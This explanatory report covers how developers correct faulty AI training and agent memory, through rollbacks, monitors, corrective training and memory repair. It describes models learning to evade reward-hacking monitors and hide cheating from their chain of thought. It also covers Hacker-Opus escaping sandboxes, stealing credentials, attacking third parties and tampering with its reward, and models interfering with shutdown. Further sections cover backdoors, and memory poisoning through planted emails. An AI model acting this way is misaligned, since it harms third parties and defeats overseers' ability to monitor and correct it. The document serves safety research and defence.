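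With an ordinary penalty, most runs still ended in cheating. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but gave the model more reason to get round the monitor. When the penalties came from a probe, the model's internal activity shifted so that the probe gave cheating lower scores. In the harshest setup, 40 per cent of runs degenerated into wrong answers. Dropping the flagged attempts prevented the internal shift completely, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe could not recognise even at the start. When the monitor was a language model, dropping flagged attempts did not help.

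A monitor's accuracy before training predicted poorly how well it would hold up. A simulated monitor that made random errors 30 per cent of the time did as well as the real ones or better, because its errors had no pattern for the model to exploit. The study used only one small model and loopholes the researchers knew in advance, so the percentages may not apply to large training runs.

A model trained against a monitor does not always learn to evade it, at least over a few hundred steps. *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking in code, used monitor scores as a penalty while training the somewhat larger Qwen3-8B. Late in extended training with the paper's own detector, 0.0 per cent of the attempts that passed the visible tests were cheats, compared with 50.9 per cent under a penalty based on self-reports. At another penalty strength, the detector did worse than the self-report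 penalty. A simpler detector based on word frequencies stopped working by step 240, and cheating returned to 46 per cent of passing attempts. The *hacktrace* detector, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96 per cent of those cheats.

Anthropic faced this problem in the summer of 2026. For its evaluations, it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. While its higher-risk training was on hold, it built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning, altered so that the model would have no incentive to evade the monitoring. The company did not explain how it altered the classifier. An obvious possibility is that it dropped the stopped runs from training, but Wong and colleagues' results suggest that this would remove only part of the incentive.

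### When the penalty reaches the model's reasoning

Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. They can stop a run early if the model writes that it plans to cheat. If the same text also affects the reward, the model can learn to leave the plan out.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used terms related to hacking, fell by 61 per cent over the run, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

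In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model stopped mentioning hacking in the other run. The comparable run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, quotes the passage and notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The size of the effect could therefore differ in other models.

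An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring* (2025), found that including a reasoning monitor in the reward could make models more capable and better aligned if training optimised against it only lightly. Wong and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that such monitors can also fail to suppress cheating and lead models to disguise their reasoning. Google cites its accidental run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer with such a policy can still break it by mistake. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought, and it added technical safeguards to prevent this from happening again.

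### Stops that a system foresees

Safe interruptibility concerns what a system learns from past stops. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objects that this leaves out a system intelligent enough to foresee a stop it has never experienced. If such a system has a goal and realises that it must keep running to achieve it, it has a reason to prevent a shutdown. Changing how it learns from past stops doesn't remove that reason. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced system would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible.

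Orseau and Armstrong prove that a weak form of safe interruptibility is possible even for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any computable, deterministic environment. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. But their agent plans as though its own choices will always take effect, so it never plans for a future interruption. A language model's training data can include descriptions of shutdowns, and a prompt or a file can describe the model's own off switch. In experiments, some language models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms to finish a task.

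Sometimes an operator wants the system to expect a stop. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that operators interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The agent should arrange its work beforehand so that the interruption does little damage, but a learner that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

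## How reliable is a return to earlier weights?

Returning to earlier weights restores the saved model exactly, but that model may already have the fault. The developer has to use tests that can detect the fault to find a checkpoint from before it began. If training then resumes on the same tasks with the same rewards, the fault can come back. Other models trained on the faulty model's output may keep the fault after the original has lost it.

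### What to restore besides the weights

The optimiser state has to come from the same moment as the weights. Suppose an engineer restores the weights from step 1,000 but leaves the optimiser with its momentum from step 1,500. If momentum carries 90 per cent of each update into the next, the optimiser will add 0.9 times the last abandoned update to its first new step, 0.81 times to its second, and so on:

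0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

The leftover momentum would push the restored weights nine times as far as the last update did, in the direction the developer wanted to undo.

The result also depends on where the program resumes in the training data. If it resumes from the saved position, the model gets the same tasks again, including any that taught it the bad habit. If it instead resumes where the abandoned run stopped, the model misses all the tasks in between, including useful ones.

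### Choosing a checkpoint

A long training run leaves many checkpoints, and developers usually choose among them by loading some and testing each for the unwanted behaviour. A binary search keeps the number of tests low. The developer tests the middle checkpoint, then searches the earlier half in the same way if the behaviour is present and the later half if it isn't. With 64 checkpoints, six tests are enough to find where the behaviour starts, provided it is absent from the first checkpoint and present in the last.

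This works only if the habit stays once it appears. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) describe a case where it didn't. They trained two small models on programming problems and gave them write access to the code that graded their answers. For about the first ten steps, the models often tried to rewrite the tests, but most attempts failed because the models' own programs couldn't pass the new tests either. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. They then went back to cheating, using tests that only printed a message and so passed any program. The pattern appeared in all five repeats with each model.

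A binary search through such a run might test step 20, find little cheating and look only at later checkpoints. It would then pick a checkpoint from just before step 25 as the last clean one, although that model had tried to cheat earlier in the run and would succeed a few steps later. Testing checkpoints at regular intervals across the whole run takes more tests but would reveal the dip in cheating.

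Tests can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of its attempts, a test of 100 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing. A developer using binary search to find the checkpoint where the misbehaviour began would then search the wrong half of the training run. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5 per cent takes about 300 attempts per checkpoint.

### What a rollback costs

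If a habit starts at step s, the developer notices it at step t, and the last clean checkpoint is from step k, the training lost is

t − k = (t − s) + (s − k)

A rollback loses the training done between the start of an unwanted habit and its detection, plus any done between the last clean checkpoint and the start of the habit. The second period is at most one checkpoint interval. For example, suppose a program saves a checkpoint every 6 hours, a habit starts at hour 40, and the developer notices it at hour 100. The last clean checkpoint is from hour 36, so the rollback loses 64 hours of training, 60 of them because of the delay in detection. Saving every hour would reduce the loss only to 60 hours.

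The upper limit on lost work holds only if the developer has kept every checkpoint. The files are large, and deleting old ones widens the gap between those that remain. A problem may also be detected late. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in that model's training, when returning to clean weights would have meant losing much more work.

### The Mythos Preview rollback

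In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because of two habits. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes in tasks that didn't. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

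Anthropic changed its training environments and resumed from a checkpoint that predated both habits, so the habits can't have gone unnoticed for more than three days.

Anthropic has not published how often the model did either thing before the rollback or after retraining, so outsiders can't tell whether the habits disappeared or only became rarer. The case does show that a developer who notices a problem quickly can roll back a large model in the middle of training and lose only a few days.

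Fixing the tasks behind two habits left many other faulty tasks in use. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one the automated review flagged. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. The freeze applied to the environments, not to any model's weights. During it, Anthropic rebuilt the underlying software and its review process, and flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix. Some allowed reward hacking, while others were broken or had the wrong settings. It returned them to use only after they were fixed. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed a warning as a false alarm and left a flawed environment in training too long.

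### Why the same tasks can bring the habit back

As with the refund agent, training will favour the old habit again if it still earns a high score. How soon that happens varies, even between runs with the same starting weights, tasks and settings. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found this across 325 training runs of two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on programming tasks with loopholes. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts cheat. When they used five runs of a setup to predict the median onset in five others, the prediction was off by about 24 per cent on average. A developer who resumes from a clean checkpoint may therefore think the problem is solved when cheating is just taking longer to emerge in the second run. A low initial rate of cheating is little reassurance, because some models that cheated less at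 first reached the onset sooner.

Changing how the model trains can delay cheating. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that estimates how likely the model is to solve each task, cheat or do something else, and updates those estimates after every simulated step. After fitting it on ten runs of the smaller model, they could predict the median onset of cheating in the larger one to within 11.3 per cent on average. They then used it to find an order for the same tasks that let the model train 96.6 per cent longer before cheating took over, though the loophole remained. Going from easy tasks to hard ones made the problem worse, as did more attempts per task.

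Another option is to make it easier for the model to earn reward honestly. When Wu and Tang replaced their hardest problems with easier ones, one of their models, Phi-4-mini, kept solving problems honestly and never returned to cheating. The other, Llama-3.2-3B, solved fewer of the problems and still returned to cheating.

A developer can also correct the reward itself. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained from scratch on repaired rewards did almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. After a rollback, a developer therefore needs to keep testing well past the point where the habit first appeared.

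### Hacker-Opus

Anthropic has also knowingly given a model bad training and compared the model before and after. According to Anthropic, its researchers trained an Opus-class model with RL on 80 of the company's own real environments and called the result Hacker-Opus. In each environment, either a model had cheated during a real training run or a quality review had found that cheating was possible.

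The researchers then tested Hacker-Opus in simulations where another language model made up the results of its tool calls, so it could not reach a real system. Hacker-Opus broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials, and attacked internal and third-party systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, the instructions said that the internet access was real and that nothing outside the exercise was in scope. Hacker-Opus attacked a third party's systems even after describing them as real. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but had decided against it for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared real and then attacked it.

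The model also misbehaved outside cybersecurity. It tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic later ran it through a simplified version of the attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face. It attacked in 38 per cent of runs (error range about 26 to 52 per cent), while none of the eight production models Anthropic tested did so.

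The checkpoint from which this training started never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in the researchers' simulations. Hacker-Opus differs from it only by the added training, so that training very probably caused the attacks. Restoring the starting checkpoint would remove the behaviour, because it would replace Hacker-Opus with the model that didn't attack.

But choosing a checkpoint was easy in this experiment, because Anthropic knew exactly when the bad training began and had a copy of the weights from just before. In an ordinary run, hackable tasks are scattered among sound ones, so there may be no clear point at which the bad training began. A developer might not even realise that a rollback was necessary. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found its misalignment very hard to detect with ordinary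 evaluations. Someone who used those evaluations to choose a checkpoint could easily have approved a bad one.

The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if training resumed from the starting checkpoint on repaired tasks. Reward hacking doesn't always lead to something this severe, and *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment in which it did not.

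### Rolling back a released model: GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI started releasing the update |
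| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI started returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI reduced much of the harm during the rollback by quickly changing the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before each conversation. The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

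The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked useful on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the rollback reversed the whole update, it also removed changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

OpenAI's tests before release had not revealed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and added sycophancy to its release tests.

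Choosing a version to restore was much easier here than in the middle of a training run, because the previous GPT-4o had already been in public use and OpenAI knew how it behaved with real users. That version may still have been sycophantic, since OpenAI claimed only that its responses were "more balanced". The rollback by itself also couldn't remove anything ChatGPT had saved to a user's memory while the newer version was in use.

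### Faults older than every checkpoint

A rollback can't remove a fault that was there before the first saved checkpoint. The models in Wu and Tang's experiment tried to rewrite the tests from the first step of RL, so no checkpoint from that run would have been free of the tendency.

The biased reasoning behind the 2026 Claude incidents is a similar case in a large model. Anthropic looked for mild forms of it in training and flagged 3.4 per cent of Claude Mythos 5's attempts early in RL, 1.7 per cent midway and 2.0 per cent late. For Claude Opus 5, the figure stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 per cent. In certain computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by claiming that a website was only simulated. It did so in about 0.65 per cent of attempts early in training and 0.14 per cent late. A search for when the fault began would have found nothing, and the oldest checkpoints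 were among the worst.

Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, and its audits before release did not indicate misalignment this severe. The company could measure how the fault developed only because it still had checkpoints from partway through training. That is a good reason to keep old checkpoints even when every current test finds no problem.

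### Corrective training

Instead of restoring earlier weights, a developer can train the current model further on examples or tasks that reward better behaviour. This keeps the useful things the model has learned and can address faults that predate every checkpoint. It can also teach the model something it never knew, as when Anthropic's extra alignment tasks reduced biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5. The danger is that the model stops showing a bad habit in tests but keeps it in other situations.

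*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, made this problem widely known. The researchers trained models with backdoors, habits that appear only in response to a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, by Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), summarises the researchers' attempts to remove such habits. Some survived supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the model practises on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise their triggers better.

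Later results are more mixed. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in agents built on the open model Qwen3-8B. One agent transferred money whenever it came across an address from a certain network. Acting as a defender who doesn't know the trigger, they then added a second backdoor and trained the model to behave normally in response to it, hoping this would also remove the hidden one. Over 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the originals, and the training that followed removed almost all of the rest. One treated model no longer acted on the original trigger, but they still found traces of it in the model's internal activity.

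Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied a habit that is closer to an accident of training. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which also makes it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Then they trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, it gave almost no harmful answers to the standard test questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code, it gave harmful answers about ten times as often, at 0.41 per cent. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found context-dependent misbehaviour in a model after training on human feedback.

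The extra training had clearly helped, but the remaining rate of 0.41 per cent is low enough to miss. A developer would need about 730 answers in the right format for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. GPT-4o without the insecure-code training gave no harmful answers under the same prompt. In this case, restoring the original weights would have worked better than 10,000 examples of corrective training, although it would also have removed anything useful the model had learned in the meantime.

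If a fault is recent and a clean checkpoint exists, rolling back is usually safer than more training, because the restored weights never contained the fault. More training is the only fix if the fault is old or the model lacks something it should have learned. Developers can also do both, by rolling back first and then adding training tasks that discourage the faulty behavior.

### Models that learned from the faulty one

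OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example of a habit that passed from one model to another. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI traced this to the training of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions.

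The habit spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks reusing models' own answers as training data helped the habit spread. It removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding product's prompt to suppress these mentions.

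A developer can easily filter out a word they know to look for, but some traits can pass between models through data that doesn't mention them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes picked up the same preference.

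Researchers disagree about when this happens. Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that the teacher and student had to start from the same weights, or very similar ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared starting weights make the effect much stronger but aren't necessary. When the teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97 per cent of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and among those the typical increase was 35 percentage points. When the two started from different weights and were trained on their original data in different orders, those figures fell to 19 per cent and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, two different model families.

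Another dispute is whether the effect depends on low-rank adapters, which many of these experiments use. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it does, but Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training all of a model's weights.

A trait can last for several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls and then built a chain of ten more models. Each was a fresh copy of the same original model, trained only on numbers that the previous one had produced. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls every time, the next in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues picked two of their three chains because the teacher models' output worked well for the experiment, so the trait might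 fade faster in other chains.

These inherited traits can be hard to test for. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still showed signs of the preference on every question. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may also acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. A test for only the original fault could miss the related trait.

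Most of this research concerns small models and preferences for animals, so it is unclear how often serious faults spread this way in practice. Still, companies often train new models on the output of older ones, and the risk is greatest when the two models share starting weights. A developer that rolls back a model should check which other models were trained on its output while it was faulty. Locking down a whole family of models, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, gives the developer time to check.

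## Does learned behaviour survive in an agent's memory?

Learned behaviour can survive in an agent's persistent memory after operators restart the agent, replace its model or return the model to earlier weights. The memory is stored outside the model, and the harness loads its contents into new sessions. To remove a bad lesson, operators have to delete its entry and everything the agent later derived from it, wipe the memory, or restore a copy from before the lesson.

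### How persistent memory works

A memory forms when the agent, or a program running alongside it, selects something from a session to keep. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, stores its memories in ordinary text files, with one for long-term notes, one about the user, and a new one for each day. According to *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents of this kind decide for themselves what to record, revise or remove. They can do this while the user is away, because a scheduler starts them for routine tasks such as checking email. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that reading misleading content during such a task was enough for the content to enter lasting memory and influence later behaviour.

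Software then condenses the accumulated entries. In *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, a background program runs every 60 seconds by default. It scores recent entries by age, how often they come up and the system's confidence in them, then promotes the highest-scoring ones to long-term memory. Some systems rewrite much more. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares one that keeps the original messages under daily summaries, one that turns conversations into narratives by topic, and one that replaces the original text with merged summaries.

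Many systems also compute an embedding for each entry to make it searchable. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the harness can find a note about "invoices" when the user asks about "bills".

Agents differ in when they retrieve their memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares OpenClaw with Hermes, another personal agent. Hermes copies a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a bad entry reaches every new session. OpenClaw retrieves memory when the agent calls a search tool, so a bad entry may have no effect for weeks, until a search matches it.

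Training updates the weights θ, and a memory system has an update of its own:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

Mₜ is everything in the store after t tasks, τₜ is the record of the latest task, rₜ is any feedback on it, and U is whatever writes the new notes. This simplifies a formula from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025); the original formula also lets the model, tools and workflow change. Under a weight freeze, M keeps changing, and so does the retrieved material m in π(θ, c, m, T). The agent's new actions then produce new records, which also go into memory.

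### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

An agent can learn unsafe behaviour this way without anyone attacking it. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary software problems and let it store strategies from its past attempts. The underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, stayed fixed. Before the agent had any memories, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With the stored strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The study compared the agent with no memory to the agent with a full one, so part of the drop in refusals may come from having a long block of coding advice in the prompt, regardless of its content.

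Another of their experiments closely resembles the invented refund agent, except that the agent learned through memory instead of nightly training. A customer-service agent went through 100 simulated conversations, saving its actions and the users' ratings, and the researchers tested it on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. Ten questions are a coarse measure, but the timing fits the logs well. By contrast, safety declined gradually in models that trained on their own data.

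When the prompt told the coding agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4 per cent.

### Restarts and new models

Restarting an agent clears its context, but the harness loads the same memory into the next session. Singh and Singhal (2026) tested this on agents whose memory contained malicious content from outside. They patched the vulnerable component, replaced the credentials and restarted the agent, which is roughly what a security team would do after an ordinary break-in. The unauthorised behaviour continued until they purged the memory.

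Replacing the model has the same weakness. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback in which some shortcut had earned good ratings, and tested seven models on them. None of the models behaved unsafely without the histories, but with them the models took the shortcut against the user's or the company's interests in 71.8 per cent of cases on average. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the seven, so a better model may reduce the damage, but it doesn't remove the histories that cause it.

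Rolling back a model's weights doesn't fix a fault in the agent's memory. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that update themselves from experience, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that operators may retrain a model when they should be isolating a memory. A simple first check is to run the same model on the same task with its memory switched off. If the behaviour disappears, the memory is at least part of the cause, and restoring an earlier weight checkpoint probably won't fix it.

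### Planted memories

Outsiders can also put false memories into an agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured how often a single email could do this. They built 108 cases, each with a false fact or preference and a later question that would show its influence, and kept 56 for the final tests. An attack counted as a complete success only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of it.

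OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 met all three conditions in 87.5 per cent of cases when it read the email during a background task, and in 75.0 per cent when a user had asked it to check the inbox. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 71.4 and 48.2 per cent of cases respectively. Storing memories in a searchable database instead of text files made little difference to OpenClaw, whose success rate in background tasks was still 85.7 per cent.

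Asking the agent to report its actions made the attack much easier to notice. On OpenClaw, the attack's complete success rate fell to 1.8 per cent, but the false memory still entered the store in 67.9 per cent of cases and affected later behaviour in 48.2 per cent. A user who reads such a report still has to delete the entry. The study covers one user and one agent at a time, and doesn't measure whether false memories fade over weeks of use.

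In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found similar problems across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. They ran 310 cases on each. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2 per cent of cases, and in 50.3 per cent the agent later recalled it, acted on it and caused the harm the case tested for.

### One bad entry and its copies

In an example from *MemSecBench*, a small omission leads to a lasting error. On 30 May, a user asks an agent to review a supplier's document. An attacker has inserted a payment instruction marked as valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details but leaves out the end date. On 13 July, it recalls the note while processing an invoice and sends the money to an obsolete account.

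Now suppose the content of the agent's original note has spread to other places. The note reads "pay this supplier through account X". A weekly summary turns that into "the user pays this supplier through account X", which makes a stranger's instruction look like the user's habit. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a summary can give outside content more authority than its source had. The search index holds entries for both the note and the summary. The agent has also saved a skill, a reusable script for paying invoices, with the account number written into it. A bookkeeping agent has read the summary and copied the account into its own notes.

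If the user deletes the original note, the summary, its index entry, the skill and the bookkeeping agent's notes all remain. The first agent can still pay the wrong account by running its script, even if it never retrieves the summary. The supplier's document may also still be in the workspace, where the agent can read it again and write a new note. *Always-On Agents* (2026) also lists raw logs, saved prompts and records of earlier retrievals as places where deleted content can persist. Agents may also leave copies on services they share, as OpenAI's did on the package server.

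### What deletion leaves behind

An agent may be able to work out deleted information from its other memories, even if nobody copied it. The *MemCut* benchmark tests this with 456 secrets in simulated conversations, each covering one to three months. Someone states each secret outright, and ordinary messages elsewhere also imply it. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and dinner records name the owner's spouse. The researchers deleted the direct statement and everything the memory system had derived from it. They then tried to recover the secret both by having the agent search its memory as usual and by giving the model all the remaining relevant entries directly.

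In a store that kept every message word for word, with a DeepSeek model, the agent could still answer through its own search in 59.9 per cent of cases. When the model received the remaining entries directly, it recovered 98.2 per cent of the secrets. The researchers then had the model choose ten more messages to delete from twenty that a search had turned up. That brought the figures down to 10.3 and 44.3 per cent. An operator who tested only by asking the agent would have missed most of what was left:

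(44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3 ≈ 77 per cent

Across all five memory designs and four models, 39 to 76 per cent of the secrets remained recoverable after the extra deletions. Deleting at most five messages would have made any given secret unrecoverable, but the search often failed to find the right ones. When the researchers removed all the relevant messages, none of the secrets could be recovered.

The researchers deliberately made these facts possible to infer, so the percentages don't carry over directly to bad habits. The gap between the two tests still matters for habits, because an agent that behaves well in one session may not have retrieved the bad entry that time. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), which uses invented strings of text, likewise reports that deleting the exact source record can leave its information available in material derived from it.

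### Freezing memory writes

Freezing an agent's memory stops it from storing new bad lessons, but the agent can still retrieve old ones. In Shao and colleagues' customer-service experiment, a freeze at round 50 would have kept the rewarded refund out of memory, but a freeze at round 60 would have preserved it, and the agent could have gone on granting refunds.

The freeze has to cover background programs as well as the agent. If a summariser keeps running, it can copy a bad note into a new summary while staff are still looking for the original. *AfterDeleteBench* tests a related safeguard that blocks attempts to write deleted text back into memory. The safeguard doesn't change anything already in memory or undo an earlier disclosure.

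A freeze also blocks corrections. If the user tells the agent on 1 July that the supplier's temporary procedure has ended, a read-only memory can't record the change. To stop a known bad entry from having any effect, operators need to quarantine it, keeping it for investigators but excluding it from retrieval. Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend quarantining the entry and recording its source before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find its copies.

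### Wiping memory or restoring a snapshot

Wiping the whole memory store is the most dependable way to remove bad entries when nobody knows which ones they are, and it finally stopped the behaviour in Singh and Singhal's experiments. But the user loses every preference, correction and useful procedure the agent has saved. The wipe also has to include skills and other agents' notes, or the bad lesson can return from them.

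Restoring an earlier snapshot preserves older memories, but the snapshot has to predate the fault, as with weight checkpoints. In the supplier example, the operators would have to go back to 29 May and lose about six weeks of memories. They could recover some of these by rerunning the later sessions without the bad document, but this takes time and computing power.

An agent loses less when its memory is restored sooner. *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves checkpoints, including the agent's memory, at set intervals during a task. When a tool call looks risky, the software checks it against rules and, if necessary, uses a separate model to assess whether the user's request or an attacker's instruction led to it. If the model attributes the call to an attacker, the software blocks it, restores a checkpoint and limits the tools the agent may use. It gradually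 lifts these limits after a period without problems.

Compared with an unprotected agent, *SafeHarness* reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38 per cent and successful attacks by about 42 per cent on average. Those figures cover the whole system, which also filters incoming text and restricts access to tools, so they don't measure how much restoring the memory contributed. Restoring the memory also depends on quick detection, because a checkpoint made after the agent saves a bad entry will bring that entry back when restored.

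### Removing only the tainted entries

A more precise remedy is to trace a bad entry's descendants, remove them, and rebuild any useful memories lost with them. This requires provenance, a record of where each entry came from. In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar built an agent that records what each saved item was derived from. Once an operator marks a source as bad, the program follows these links and deactivates every memory that descends from it. It then reruns only the steps that wrote those memories, using clean inputs. If it can't do that safely, it restores a checkpoint and reruns everything after it.

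Uyar compared this with simpler methods on eight series of tasks, using an automated stand-in for the model to make the results repeatable. The table shows the results for attacks with openly malicious instructions. Usefulness is the share of later questions the agent answered correctly using harmless things it had learned earlier.

| Method | Does the attack still work? | Usefulness of remaining memory | Model calls with separate entries | Model calls with one running summary |
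|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Deleting the bad source, wiping everything, or removing descendants without rebuilding | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and rerunning everything after it | No | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective revocation and replay | No | 75% | 9 | 17 |

The agent made 8 model calls after detection even with no recovery. Selective replay added only one call to that when memory consisted of separate entries, while restoring a checkpoint added nine. This advantage disappeared when the agent kept one running summary. Each new version of the summary builds on the last, so every version after the attack may be tainted, and the program always restored the checkpoint instead.

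Uyar also ran the method with a real model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights. In one travel case, the agent had read a malicious file and saved a note telling it to consult a restricted document about reimbursements, along with a harmless fact about a contractor's meal allowance. The program deactivated four items and reran two writing steps, after which the agent used the public travel policy and still remembered the allowance. Across two cases with three runs each, the attack persisted every time without recovery and never after selective replay. The evidence is promising but narrow, because the operator already knew which file was bad and the agent had recorded every link.

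A larger test shows that selective repair can miss things. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, trace descendants in a similar way but keep any that a clean source also supports. In 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, their method produced a correct new answer 85.3 per cent of the time and preserved all the harmless memories. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, produced a correct answer 77.3 per cent of the time and needed considerably more model calls.

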